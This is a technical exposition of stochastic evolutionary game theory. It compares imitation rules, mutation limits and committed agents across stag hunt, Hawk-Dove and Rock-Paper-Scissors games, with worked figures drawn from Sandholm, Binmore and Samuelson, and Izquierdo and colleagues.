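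μ(K + 1)/μ(K) = (N − K)/(K + 1) × K/(N − K − 1) × a(K)/b(K + 1)

The first fraction also appeared under direct choice, where its product gave the binomial factor. The second is new and arises because an agent must meet somebody to copy. When the ratios are multiplied together, the two fractions almost cancel, leaving a factor of (N − 1)/(K(N − K)) relative to the state with one stag hunter. With 20 agents, this factor falls from 1 when one agent hunts stag to 0.19 when ten do, whereas the binomial factor rose from 20 to 184,756 over the same range. Copying therefore replaces the pull towards an even mix with a weak push towards everyone or no one hunting stag.

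The mean dynamic changes too. Under the Fermi rule it is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh((4x − 2.1)/(2η))

which is zero at x = 0, 0.525 and 1 whatever the noise level. Copiers who start above 52.5% head for stag even at η = 1.2, where direct choosers all end up at 39%. A spell of confusion that would wreck a stag convention among direct choosers only slows copiers down, because they still copy the better strategy more often than the worse one.

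### What decides the long run

When mutation is rare, a population of copiers spends nearly all its time with everyone hunting hare or everyone hunting stag. Mutants appear equally often in both states, so the mutation rate cancels out when we compare the time spent in each. The comparison then depends on how much likelier a lone stag hunter is to convert a population of hare hunters than a lone hare hunter is to convert a population of stag hunters. The ratio of these two fixation probabilities is the product of a(K)/b(K) over all the mixed states, from K = 1 to N − 1.

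A product over many states is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms. In his paper on committed agents, Sandholm defines

J(x) = ∫₀ˣ ln(a(y)/b(y)) dy

where a and b are now the copying chances in a large population with a share y hunting stag. J rises with x wherever a stag hunter is more likely to be copied than a hare hunter, and falls where the reverse holds. In a stag hunt it starts at 0, drops until x reaches 0.525, and then climbs. For a large population the time spent with everyone hunting stag, relative to the time with everyone hunting hare, is roughly exp(N·J(1)). If J(1) is positive, stag prevails in the long run, and if it is negative, hare does. Its size sets how quickly the losing convention's share shrinks as the population grows. In a coordination game like this one, the winner is the same whether mutation vanishes before the population grows or afterwards, which is not so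 in Hawk-Dove.

For the Fermi rule, ln(a/b) is just the payoff difference divided by η. Hence

J(x) = (2x² − 2.1x)/η and J(1) = −0.1/η

This is the potential per agent divided by the noise level, which is the direct logit expression without the entropy term. Hare is again selected at every η.

In a finite population, hare's lead is larger than J alone implies. A direct chooser considering stag counts all K stag hunters as possible partners, but an imitator looks at an actual stag hunter, who has only K − 1 possible partners and so earns a little less. Izquierdo and colleagues regard this distinction as usually minor unless the population is small, but here it multiplies hare's lead by about 45 at η = 0.5, whatever the population size. A population of 20 direct choosers spends 55 times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag. For 20 imitators, the ratio is about 2,400.

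The same function also covers populations without mutation, provided a fixed number of committed agents always play each strategy. If the committed agents instead make up a fixed share of the population, an extra term appears. Sandholm shows that this term approaches the entropy function when both committed groups are large and nearly equal. The binomial pull then returns, because an imitator among so many committed stag and hare hunters sees both strategies about equally often, much as if he were reading them off a list.

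### Three ways of copying

Under the Fermi rule, the reviser compares two payoffs, but people who copy may well attend to only one. The *Online Appendix to "Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents"* (Sandholm, 2012) describes two rules of this kind. Under imitation of success, the reviser looks at the other agent's payoff and copies with a probability proportional to it. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, he looks at his own payoff, and the further it falls below some aspiration, the more likely he is to copy whomever he meets.

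For the stag hunt, let the first rule copy in proportion to the other agent's payoff plus 0.5, so that even a stag hunter who has earned nothing finds an occasional follower. Let the second abandon a strategy in proportion to 4.5 minus the reviser's own payoff. With λ as the constant of proportionality, the chances are

success: a = λ(4x + 0.5), b = λ(2.6)

dissatisfaction: a = λ(2.4), b = λ(4.5 − 4x)

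Both rules give a − b = λ(4x − 2.1), so they have the same mean dynamic, dx/dt = λx(1 − x)(4x − 2.1), which is the replicator equation. Over any fixed period, two large populations following these rules would be practically impossible to tell apart.

However, the long run depends on the ratio a/b, which differs between them. The table gives the odds that a meeting between a stag hunter and a hare hunter favours the better strategy, first when stag's payoff is 1 higher (at 77.5% stag) and then when hare's is 1 higher (at 27.5% stag).

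| Copying rule | Odds for stag when it pays 1 more | Odds for hare when it pays 1 more | J(1) | Long-run winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, η = 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | −0.20 | hare |
| Success (other's payoff + 0.5) | 1.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | −0.18 | hare |
| Dissatisfaction (4.5 − own payoff) | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | +0.10 | stag |

With 100 agents and very rare mutation, a population that imitates success spends about 120 million times as long all hunting hare as all hunting stag. If agents instead imitate out of dissatisfaction, the population spends about 4,800 times as long all hunting stag as all hunting hare.

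The reversal comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean for any quantity that varies. Stag's payoff varies between 0 and 4 as the population changes, while hare's is fixed. Under imitation of success, stag's payoff governs moves from hare to stag. The factor 4x + 0.5 averages 2.5 over all states, but its geometric mean is only 2.18, against a constant 2.6 for moves the other way. Hare would also win on ordinary averages, but the curvature widens its lead. Under dissatisfaction, stag's payoff governs moves away from stag. The factor 4.5 − 4x also averages 2.5, which is above the constant 2.4 for moves away from hare, but its geometric mean is again 2.18, which is below 2.4, so stag wins.

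The same pattern holds when all but one agent hunt the same animal. A stag hunter among other stag hunters earns 4, close to his aspiration, and rarely switches, so a lone hare hunter is 4.8 times as likely to switch to stag as to convert someone else to hare. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters is only 1.9 times as likely to switch to hare as to convert someone else to stag.

In Sandholm's example, hunting hare yields 2 and hunting stag yields 3 or 1, depending on whether the other player also hunts stag, so neither strategy is risk-dominant. J(1) is −0.045 under imitation of success and +0.045 under dissatisfaction. Because neither value is zero, a small change in payoffs can lead either rule to select the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Sandholm adds that Maruta found a similar contrast in 2002, in a model without imitation, between agents who respond to the payoff of the alternative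 strategy and agents who respond to the payoff of their current one.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem that noisy best responders always select the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this kind. The theorem requires the odds of an error to depend only on the payoff difference. The Fermi rule meets this condition, as its equal odds in the table show. Under the other two rules, the odds also depend on payoff levels, so the same gap of 1 gives different odds on either side of the dividing line.

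### Muddling through

A dissatisfaction rule, under which the efficient equilibrium can prevail, has a natural origin. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994 working paper, published 1997), an agent who gets a chance to revise compares his recent average payoff, plus a random personal shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, he drops his strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, occasionally adopting the other strategy by mistake.

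If the shock is uniform, the probability of dropping a strategy falls linearly as its payoff rises. If hunters aspire to 2.1, the value of a hare, and their shocks are uniform between −2.4 and 2.4, they drop a strategy with probability (4.5 − payoff)/4.8, which is the third rule in the table.

Binmore and Samuelson's criterion for the long-run winner is the integral in J(1), written in terms of these abandonment probabilities. They find that an efficient equilibrium always wins if it is also risk-dominant, and can win even if it is not. In one of their examples, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. When everyone uses the same strategy, agents never abandon the efficient one but abandon the inefficient one with probability 1/2. The efficient state is then (4/3)ᴺ times as common as the other, or nearly two million times with 50 agents.

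Their explanation depends on how the population moves between conventions. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, simultaneous mistakes carry the population straight past the states that favour the existing convention. Muddlers have to cross those states one switch at a time while being pulled back towards that convention, so the strength of the pull matters as well as the number of switches needed.

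Varying the amount of irrelevant noise tests this explanation. If a reviser sometimes drops his strategy for reasons unrelated to the game, and otherwise follows the aspiration rule, both abandonment rates rise. The lower one rises by more, so their ratio moves closer to one. In the stag hunt, J(1) changes sign once about 47% of revisers drop their strategies for outside reasons, and hare wins from there on. More generally, Binmore and Samuelson prove that enough background noise always restores the risk-dominant equilibrium when abandonment falls linearly with payoff. They conclude that risk dominance is the better guide in games that matter little to the players.

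They also find that the efficient equilibrium does better when the safe strategy's payoff varies little, or is highest against an opponent who takes the risk. They point to experiments by Straub, in which the risk-dominant equilibrium was the most common outcome in seven of eight games. The exception was the only game where the safe strategy earned more against the risky strategy than against itself. A single game is weak support, though the result is what their model would lead us to expect.

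Muddling also shortens the time a population takes to reach its long-run behaviour when mutation is rare. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 agents, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a convention that 33 mistakes can overturn. The expected wait is about 10⁷² periods if agents otherwise always choose best responses, and about 300,000 if they muddle. Muddlers need a mutation only to leave the state where everyone plays the same strategy, and after that their own errors can move them to the other convention.

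How easily agents who copy one another switch between stag and hare depends on how error-prone they are. With 20 agents, a lone stag hunter converts a population of dissatisfied hare hunters about once in 370 attempts. Under the Fermi rule with η = 0.5, this happens about once in 42 billion attempts, and even the easier conversion, from stag to hare, happens only about once in 17 million. By contrast, 20 agents using direct logit choice at the same noise level need only about 28,000 revisions to get from all stag to an even split.

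### Looking at more than one peer

So far each reviser has looked at one other agent. Under imitative logit he may look at several. With two strategies and expected payoffs, larger samples do not change the long-run odds, so they give the better strategy no extra advantage.

The reviser is a random agent and his c − 1 peers are random others, so together they form a random group of c, in which each member is equally likely to be the one revising. Suppose k of the group hunt stag. Let s = exp(π/η) for stag's payoff and h the same for hare's. The chance that the reviser hunts hare and moves to stag is

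(c − k)/c × ks/(ks + (c − k)h)

and the chance that he hunts stag and moves to hare is

k/c × (c − k)h/(ks + (c − k)h)

Dividing the first by the second gives s/h = exp(payoff difference/η), which doesn't depend on k or c. Since this ratio is the same for every possible group, it also holds for the average over groups, and so for the whole population. Fermi revision with one sampled peer and imitative logit revision with everybody sampled therefore give the same J. In a finite population, the fixation probabilities depend only on these ratios, so a lone stag hunter's chance of fixation stays at one in 42 billion however many peers each reviser samples.

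What c changes is the pace. When the payoff difference is small compared with η, the net flow towards stag is the difference between the two chances, or about k(c − k)/c² times the payoff difference over η. In a large population k(c − k) averages c(c − 1)x(1 − x), which gives

dx/dt ≈ (c − 1)/c × x(1 − x) × (payoff difference)/η

The factor is 1/2 with one sampled peer, 2/3 with two, and 0.9 with nine. Here, sampling the whole population at most doubles the speed compared with sampling one peer, but the gain can be much greater when payoff differences are large and the better strategy is rare, as in the earlier example where 10% of agents used it.

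The speed of copying matters when mutation is also changing the population. When η = 4, payoffs influence copying only mildly. If the mutation rate is 10% and c = 2, copying is then too slow to sustain a stag majority, and a large population settles at about 28% stag wherever it starts. With c = 3, a stag convention survives at about 75%, and with very large samples at 84%. Larger samples help only by strengthening selection relative to mutation, and reducing the mutation rate would also rescue the stag convention. A modeller who varied only c could easily but wrongly conclude that larger samples favour cooperation as such.

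The cancellation depends on there being two strategies. With three, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, the number of sampled peers can affect which of them survive.

### Lucky meetings

All these calculations give each strategy its expected payoff. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead paired agents at random and let them respond to the average payoff each strategy actually earned. As the mutation rate goes to zero, their model selects the efficient equilibrium of a two-strategy coordination game, even when the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

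Miękisz's version of their model, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows why. In each period every agent plays one partner, and then everyone adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff. Suppose 100 agents all hunt hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake. If chance pairs those two together, stag earns an average of 4 against 2.1 for hare, and the whole population moves to stag. Moving back takes 33 simultaneous mistakes, even in the worst case for stag, where every mistaken hare hunter meets a stag hunter. When agents responded to expected payoffs, the move to stag took 52 mistakes and the move back took 48.

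Transitions to stag are also quick. If each agent errs 1% of the time, then about once every 270 periods two agents who hunt stag by mistake meet and the rest of the population copies them.

More rounds between revisions make such luck rarer but still possible. With ten rounds, the two mistaken stag hunters must meet at least six times for stag to come out ahead. In a group of 100, the probability of that is about two in ten billion. This probability doesn't shrink as mutation becomes rarer, and the chance of 33 mistakes falls far faster than the chance of two. Stag therefore still wins if mutation is rare enough.

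Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, trace the disagreement with Kandori, Mailath and Rob to the order in which limits are taken. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, the efficient equilibrium is selected for any finite number of rounds between decisions. If the mutation rate is held fixed while the number of rounds grows, the long-run distribution generally approaches the one under expected payoffs, which favours hare. A model of people who interact many times between decisions and occasionally err is probably closer to the second case.

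The result also depends partly on agents revising simultaneously, because one lucky meeting can then change everybody's strategy. Miękisz shows that if agents revise one at a time and the mutation rate is fixed at a low level, a large enough population spends nearly all its time with most agents playing the risk-dominant strategy. A large population has the same effect as many rounds, because chance pairings average out.

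Binmore and Samuelson's result can favour the same equilibrium, but for a different reason. Ellison and colleagues note that Binmore and Samuelson's model leaves out matching noise. When the chance of abandoning a strategy is linear in its payoff, that chance is the same on average after one encounter as after a thousand, so matching noise does not affect the long-run winner.

The Fermi rule isn't linear, so matching does affect it. If revisers compare the results of single encounters at η = 0.5, the dividing line between the two conventions falls from 52.5% stag to 50.4%. J(1) rises from −0.20 to −0.03, which still favours hare, but by much less.

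## Hawk-Dove with rare mutation and with large populations

In the stag hunt, the same convention wins in the long run whether mutation vanishes before the population grows or after. But the order matters in games where each strategy does better when it is rare. The standard example is Hawk-Dove, in which two players meet over a prize worth 4. Two Doves share it and get 2 each. A Hawk who meets a Dove takes 3 and leaves 1. Two Hawks fight until nothing is left, so each gets 0. If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk expects 3(1 − x) and a Dove expects 2 − x, so Hawk's advantage is 1 − 2x.

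The even mix, x = 1/2, is an equilibrium. The two monomorphic states are not, because a lone Dove among Hawks earns 1 where they earn 0, and a lone Hawk among Doves earns 3 where they earn 2. Suppose agents follow the Fermi rule, and with probability ε a reviser mutates, which here means that he takes the strategy he was not using. The mean dynamic is then

dx/dt = (1 − ε) x(1 − x) tanh((1 − 2x)/(2η)) + ε(1 − 2x)

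Both terms push towards one half from either side, at any noise level and any mutation rate. A large population therefore heads for the even mix and, over any fixed span of time, stays near it. (Payoffs in this section count the whole population, the reviser included, which keeps the advantage at exactly 1 − 2x.)

### Two limits, two predictions

The long-run prediction depends on the function J, the running total of the log-odds that copying favours Hawk. In this game J(x) = (x − x²)/η. It is zero when everyone plays the same strategy and peaks at 1/(4η) in the even mix. Sandholm's paper on committed agents contains a theorem, which he credits in part to Binmore and Samuelson, that covers all two-strategy games under imitation with mutation. If ε goes to zero first and N then goes to infinity (the small-noise double limit),

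(1/N) ln(μ(1)/μ(0)) → J(1)

and the weight of every mixed state, relative to the monomorphic ones, shrinks in proportion to ε. If N goes to infinity first and ε then goes to zero (the large-population double limit),

(1/N) ln μ(x) → J(x) − max J

for all states x at once.

In the rare-mutation limit, the population spends all its time at the ends of the line in any game, and J(1) determines which end is favoured, as in the stag hunt. In the large-population limit, long-run probability concentrates where J is highest and falls exponentially with population size elsewhere. The two limits agree in a stag hunt, where J is highest at one of the ends, but not in Hawk-Dove, where J is highest in the interior.

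Here J(1) = 0, and by symmetry the population spends half its time all playing Hawk and half all playing Dove in the small-noise limit. If Hawk's advantage were slightly larger, at 1.2 − 2x, the equilibrium would have 60% Hawks and J(1) would be 0.2/η. With 100 agents, η = 1 and very rare mutation, the population would then spend about 400 million times as long all playing Hawk as all playing Dove. The model would therefore predict a long-run state in which everyone earns nothing and anyone could do better by switching.

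### Bad luck against mutation

A population at the even mix can lose one strategy through a long run of unlikely copying. It can then recover that strategy only through a mutant. The long-run distribution depends on which of these two rare events takes longer to happen.

When the share x of Hawks is below one half, a meeting between a Hawk and a Dove favours Hawk by exp((1 − 2x)/η) to 1, so each step towards all Dove is less likely than the step back by that factor. Multiplying these factors over the N/2 steps from the middle to the edge gives roughly exp(N/(4η)) for the wait to get there. The wait for a mutant is 1/ε, which does not depend on N. Setting the two waits equal gives a rough dividing line at ε = exp(−N/(4η)). At η = 1, that is about 0.007 for 20 agents and 10⁻¹¹ for 100.

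An exact calculation gives a lower dividing line. With 20 agents and η = 1, a population at the even mix takes about 5,500 revisions on average, or some 280 per agent, to lose one of its strategies by chance. Once it is at that edge, a single mutant has a 55% chance of growing to half the population before its strategy disappears again, so recovery takes about 1.8/ε revisions. The two waits are equal at ε of roughly 0.0003, about a twentieth of the rough figure. With 100 agents, losing a strategy takes about five trillion revisions, and the waits are equal at 3 × 10⁻¹³. The rough figure is too high because it compares one state in the middle with one at the edge. The population spreads its time over many states around the middle, and most revisions there change nothing. For larger populations the dividing line is close to 0.23 exp(−N/4)/√N.

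The share of time spent in the monomorphic states falls fairly gradually as the mutation rate ε rises. For a population of 20, it is 97% at ε = 10⁻⁵, 76% at 10⁻⁴, 23% at 10⁻³ and 2% at 10⁻².

This also shows that if the two limits are taken together, the selected state depends on their relative speeds. If the mutation rate shrinks with the population as exp(−cN) and η = 1, the monomorphic states are selected when c is above 1/4 and the even mix when c is below it. Sandholm cites unpublished work by Fudenberg and Hojman (2009) on this case.

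This problem does not arise when agents choose directly from the list of strategies, because a strategy that nobody uses can return at any revision. Sandholm (2010) proved in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* that, for a broad class of noisy best-response rules in two-strategy games, including logit, the small-noise and large-population limits give the same result whether they are taken in either order or together in any way.

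### How rare is rare enough?

Researchers often work with the small-noise limit because it requires only fixation probabilities. Simulations and comparisons of time scales had suggested a rule of thumb that this works if εN² is far below one, provided the game has no stable mix. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) replaced this rule with a theorem on how small ε must be to keep the error below a chosen tolerance. They measured the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the approximate share of time in each state.

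In two-strategy games without a stable mix, the rare-mutation approximation is accurate enough if ε is below the tolerance times a number of order 1/(N ln N). In coexistence games such as Hawk-Dove, ε must be below the tolerance times a number of order exp(−N)/√N. The bounds differ because a mutant's strategy in a coordination or dominance game takes over or dies out fairly quickly, in a time of order N ln N if it takes over, so another mutant rarely appears in the meantime. In Hawk-Dove, both strategies may persist for a very long time. Wu and colleagues proved the result for the Fermi rule and extended it to other smooth imitation rules in which a higher payoff always makes copying more likely.

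They treat payoffs and β as fixed numbers of order one, so the exp(−N) in their statement gives only the scaling with N. Taken literally, it would require a mutation rate below 10⁻⁴⁴ for 100 agents. The formula in their appendix, applied to this game at η = 1, contains a factor of √N and exp((N − 1)²/(4N)), whose exponent matches the N/4 found above. The table gives the mutation rates for this game and, for comparison, for a game in which both strategies always earn the same payoff.

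| Agents | Rough estimate, exp(−N/4) | Half the time in monomorphic states | 1% error, Hawk-Dove | 1% error, equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Increasing the population from 20 to 100 agents tightens the rare-mutation requirement about sevenfold when payoffs are equal, and by a factor of a billion in Hawk-Dove.

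Recent work still relies on the rare-mutation approximation. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) states that it remains valid well beyond the strict limit of vanishing mutation. The theorem supports this for coordination games, but not for games where strategies can coexist. For games with more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues offer only what they call an optimistic guess, that the milder threshold applies as long as no subset of the strategies has a stable mix.

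### Firms and genes

Binmore and Samuelson took the population to infinity first. They admitted in their 1994 working paper that they saw no obvious principle for choosing the order, but objected that the reverse order can leave the process "stuck" where a strategy has died out by accident. In Sandholm's account, they later argued that people experiment and make careless choices too often for economists to treat mutation as the rarest force in their models. Sandholm agrees, but adds that genetic mutations may well be rare enough for the small-noise limit to suit biology. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, still cite the economic argument as a reason to study large populations. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) defends vanishing mutation as tractable and "biologically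 plausible", since mutations are rare compared with selection and chance.

The numbers support the economic half of this argument. If 100 shopkeepers each make an arbitrary choice once in 1,000 revisions, their mutation rate is about three billion times the dividing line at η = 1. The monomorphic prediction would apply only if the shopkeepers were improbably careful, or few in number.

In the biological half, rare mutation alone does not justify ignoring the mix. A population of 1,000 at η = 1 would need a mutation rate below 10⁻¹¹⁰, far lower than that of any gene. Weak selection can make the small-noise limit valid, because the exponent is N/(4η) and a large η shrinks it. Wu and colleagues show that if Nβ stays of order one as the population grows, the mutation threshold is of order 1/(N ln N) for every game, including Hawk-Dove. For 1,000 individuals, that means η of about 1,000, so a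 payoff gap of 1 shifts the odds of copying by 0.1%. Biologists often assume selection that weak.

### Agents who never switch

The limits disagree only because a strategy can go extinct, so they should agree in a model that rules out extinction. Sandholm's model does this by including committed agents. He has in mind people who never reconsider their choice because the matter is too minor or they are too occupied with other things.

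Suppose 20 ordinary agents follow the Fermi rule at η = 1 with no mutation, alongside one committed Hawk and one committed Dove. If all 20 play Dove, the next reviser meets the committed Hawk with probability 1/21 and copies it with probability 0.73. The first new Hawk therefore appears after about 29 revisions on average, compared with a million if there were no committed agents and a mutation rate of one in a million. In the long run, the 20 agents all play the same strategy 0.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% with that mutation rate and no committed agents.

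Sandholm proved that this holds generally for two strategies. With a fixed number of agents committed to each strategy, both orders of limits give the large-population result, (1/N) ln μ(x) → J(x) − max J. The committed agents can be a vanishing fraction of the population because they only need to keep each strategy visible.

He conjectures that the two orders also agree with three or more strategies, but the proof is incomplete. He sketches an argument that works when committed agents make up a small fixed share of the population and the game has a single stable mix of all its strategies. If the share of committed agents vanishes, the existing methods fail because they rely on bounding the chance of moving away from an unstable state, and near a monomorphic state the chance of any movement goes to zero. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) still listed the general question as open in *Large Deviations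 and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*.

### How far the population strays from the mix

A population that keeps both strategies still wanders around the even mix, by an amount of order 1/√N. Izquierdo and colleagues tested this in simulations of the rule from the earlier example with 30 agents, under which a reviser copies a random peer who earned more in a single encounter. In Hawk-Dove a Hawk out-earns a Dove exactly when the Hawk has met a Dove. A step towards Hawk therefore has probability x(1 − x)², a step towards Dove has probability x²(1 − x), and the mean dynamic is

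dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

At the even mix, a revision changes x by 1/N with probability 1/4, and increases and decreases are equally likely. This adds 1/(4N²) to the variance of x at each revision. The mean dynamic shrinks any small deviation at rate 1/2 per unit of time, which removes a fraction 1/N of the variance at each revision. These effects balance when the variance is 1/(4N), which is a standard deviation of 1/(2√N).

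| Agents | Predicted standard deviation | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1118 | 0.1131 |
| 200 | 0.0354 | 0.0367 |
| 2,000 | 0.0112 | 0.0110 |

The prediction strictly applies only to large populations, but it is off by about 1% with 20 agents. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that it stays accurate because, over a wide range of states, the pull towards the mix is nearly proportional to the deviation and the random steps are nearly constant in size. Even so, a population of 20 will often include 12 or 13 Hawks.

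The same calculation for the Fermi rule gives a standard deviation of √(η/(2N)), or 0.16 for 20 agents at η = 1. The edges are 0.5 from the mix, which is about three standard deviations with 20 agents and seven with 100. Copying on single encounters keeps the population closer to the mix. The odds of a step up against a step down are (1 − x)/x, so J is the binary entropy function, which peaks at ln 2, or 0.69, instead of 0.25. With 20 agents, the mutation rate at which the population divides its time evenly between mixed and monomorphic states falls from about one in 3,000 to roughly one in two million.

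## Rock-Paper-Scissors, extinction and the number of peers sampled

With two strategies, the population state moves along a line. With three, it can also go round in circles. The standard example is Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. Let a win pay w, a loss cost ℓ and a tie pay nothing. If R, P and S are the shares of the three strategies, their expected payoffs are

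Rock: wS − ℓP, Paper: wR − ℓS, Scissors: wP − ℓR

The only Nash equilibrium is the even mix, with a third of the population on each strategy.

Rock-Paper-Scissors has no potential, because payoff gains don't add up to zero around every closed loop of switches. If two agents play only each other and both start with Rock, one gains w by switching to Paper, and the other then gains ℓ by following. They can move to Scissors and then back to Rock in the same way. All six switches are profitable and the gains total 3(w + ℓ), yet the pair ends where it began. In a larger population, the payoffs from everyone else cancel around the loop, so the gains still don't add up to zero. The formula that gave the long-run distribution for the stag hunt therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the method of multiplying ratios along a line of states.

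The mean dynamic is still manageable. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, tracks the product of the three shares, V = R × P × S, which is largest at the even mix and zero when any strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation,

d(ln V)/dt = K(w − ℓ)(1 − 3(RP + PS + SR))

where K again sets the speed. The last bracket is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else. If winning pays more than losing costs ("good" Rock-Paper-Scissors), V rises and the population spirals in to the even mix. If the two are equal (the standard game), V never changes and the population circles forever on a closed orbit. If losing costs more ("bad" Rock-Paper-Scissors), the population spirals out towards the edge, where strategies die out.

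### Alternatives from a list or from the crowd

Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents playing the standard game, starting with 800 on Rock and 100 each on Paper and Scissors. A revising agent compares his payoff with that of one alternative strategy and switches only if the alternative has a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the gap. At first the alternative was the strategy of a randomly met agent, and under this imitation rule the population made large cycles. Partway through the run they changed only the source of the alternative, drawing it at random from the list of strategies. The cycles quickly became much smaller but never stopped.

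The mean dynamics largely explain both halves of the run. The imitative rule leads to the replicator equation, which has closed orbits, while the direct rule leads to the Smith dynamic, under which a large population approaches an even mix of the three strategies from any starting state.

At the starting state, Paper earns 0.7, Rock earns 0 and Scissors loses 0.7. Under imitation, Paper's share grows by only 3.5 percentage points per unit of time, because only one reviser in ten meets a Paper player. Under the direct rule, its share grows by 17.5 points, because half of the revisions by agents playing Rock or Scissors consider Paper. A scarce strategy with a high payoff therefore recovers much sooner under the direct rule, before the strategy it beats can crowd out everything else.

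Near the even mix, an agent is about equally likely to meet each of the three strategies, so this advantage fades. The pull towards the mix becomes very weak, and the random steps of 1,000 agents are enough to keep small cycles going.

### How long all three strategies last

Without mutation, a population of imitators always ends up with a single strategy. The payoffs determine whether this takes a few hundred revisions or too many to observe in practice.

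For the good game, Izquierdo and colleagues set w = 2 and ℓ = 1 and used imitation driven by dissatisfaction. In runs of 500 revisions per agent, a population of 50 very quickly settled on one strategy, and a population of 100 took somewhat longer. Populations of 250 and 1,000 kept all three strategies throughout. They then ran 1,000 simulations for each population size they tried between 50 and 200, starting as near the even mix as possible. The logarithm of the time until a strategy disappeared rose linearly with the population size N, so the time itself grew exponentially. Chance typically moves each strategy's share about 1.5/√N away from one third, which is 21 percentage points with 50 agents and 5 with 1,000.

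In the standard game, the population has no tendency to return to the centre. The N revisions per unit of time each move the state by about 1/N in a partly random direction, adding a variance of order 1/N. The population therefore takes a time of order N to drift from the centre to the edge, far less than in the good game. In the bad game, the population moves outward on its own, and the time to reach the edge grows only with the logarithm of N.

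The way payoffs are computed also matters. Izquierdo and colleagues started 500 agents near the even mix of the standard game and let them imitate with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. After 1,000 revisions per agent, 84 of 100 runs were still cycling among all three strategies when payoffs came from complete matching, but 85 of 100 had reached a monomorphic state when each payoff came from a single match. The mean dynamic is the replicator equation in both cases.

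Single matches add randomness that the mean dynamic leaves out. At the even mix, all expected payoffs are equal, so agents have no reason to switch under complete matching. With single matches, one agent has usually just won while another has lost, and about 15% of revisions still lead to a switch. These switches cancel on average, but they move the population between orbits much faster than under complete matching.

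Under the copying rule from the Hawk-Dove simulations, agents copy a random peer who did better in a single match. This removes the difference between good and bad Rock-Paper-Scissors games, because only the order of the payoffs matters, and a win beats a tie and a tie beats a loss whatever w and ℓ are. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) proves that the mean dynamic then has closed orbits for all values of w and ℓ. With w = 2 and ℓ = 1, a population of such agents would lose its protection against extinction.

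Mutation brings lost strategies back, but it must do so quickly enough to keep the population cycling regularly. Izquierdo and colleagues tested this with the hypercycle game, in which five strategies form a ring and each earns 1 against the one before it and nothing against the others. The replicator equation has a stable cycle in this game, along which each strategy becomes extremely scarce. With 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 10⁻³, the cycles were almost perfectly regular, and each strategy ranged from about 800 users down to none. At 10⁻⁴, each strategy still dominated at times, but the cycle was no longer regular. At the higher rate, a missing strategy gets a new user about once every five revisions per agent. At the lower rate, this takes about 50 revisions per agent, long enough for the strategy it should have replaced to take over almost completely.

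### When noise replaces a cycle with a stable mix

Logit noise can do more than keep strategies alive if agents choose directly. Suppose the population is slightly away from the even mix. As agents revise, their old choices disappear at rate 1. Their new choices respond to payoffs, which turns the deviation around the mix and also stretches or shrinks it at the rate (ℓ − w)/(6η). The deviation as a whole therefore grows at the rate

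(ℓ − w)/(6η) − 1

The growth rate of a small deviation from the even mix is negative at every noise level in the good and standard games, so the population settles there. In the bad game it is negative only if η exceeds (ℓ − w)/6, which is about 0.17 when ℓ = 2 and w = 1. With these payoffs, a small deviation shrinks at rate 0.33 when η is 0.25 and grows at rate 0.67 when η is 0.1.

When noise falls below the threshold, the mix becomes unstable and the population approaches a small cycle around it. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. Hommes and Ochea proved in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (2012) that it can produce stable cycles under logit choice with only three strategies, which is impossible under the replicator equation. As noise falls further, the cycle grows and approaches the cycle of agents who always choose a best response.

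That limiting cycle is a triangle named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 gave the first example of learning that fails to converge. With ℓ = 2 and w = 1, its corners have shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Every strategy therefore keeps at least a seventh of the population, whereas imitators in the same game spiral outward until strategies disappear. Izquierdo and colleagues found that 100 best responders followed the triangle somewhat irregularly and 1,000 followed it very closely. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites examples of such cycles from both theory and experiments.

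Logit noise does not stabilise the mix for imitators. If they sample one peer, a small deviation grows at rate (ℓ − w)/(12η), which is positive in the bad game however large η is. Noise slows the spiral but does not reverse it, because agents who copy at random reproduce the existing shares on average. Choosing at random from the list of strategies would instead pull the shares back to one third.

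Mutation is a random choice of that kind. With ℓ = 2, w = 1 and η = 1, a mutation rate above 1/13 (about 7.7%) makes the even mix stable under the Fermi rule. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, found the same pattern in a general version of the model. High mutation gives a stable mix, and low mutation gives a stable cycle for some payoffs. Without mutation, the swings can keep growing, but small disturbances destroy them.

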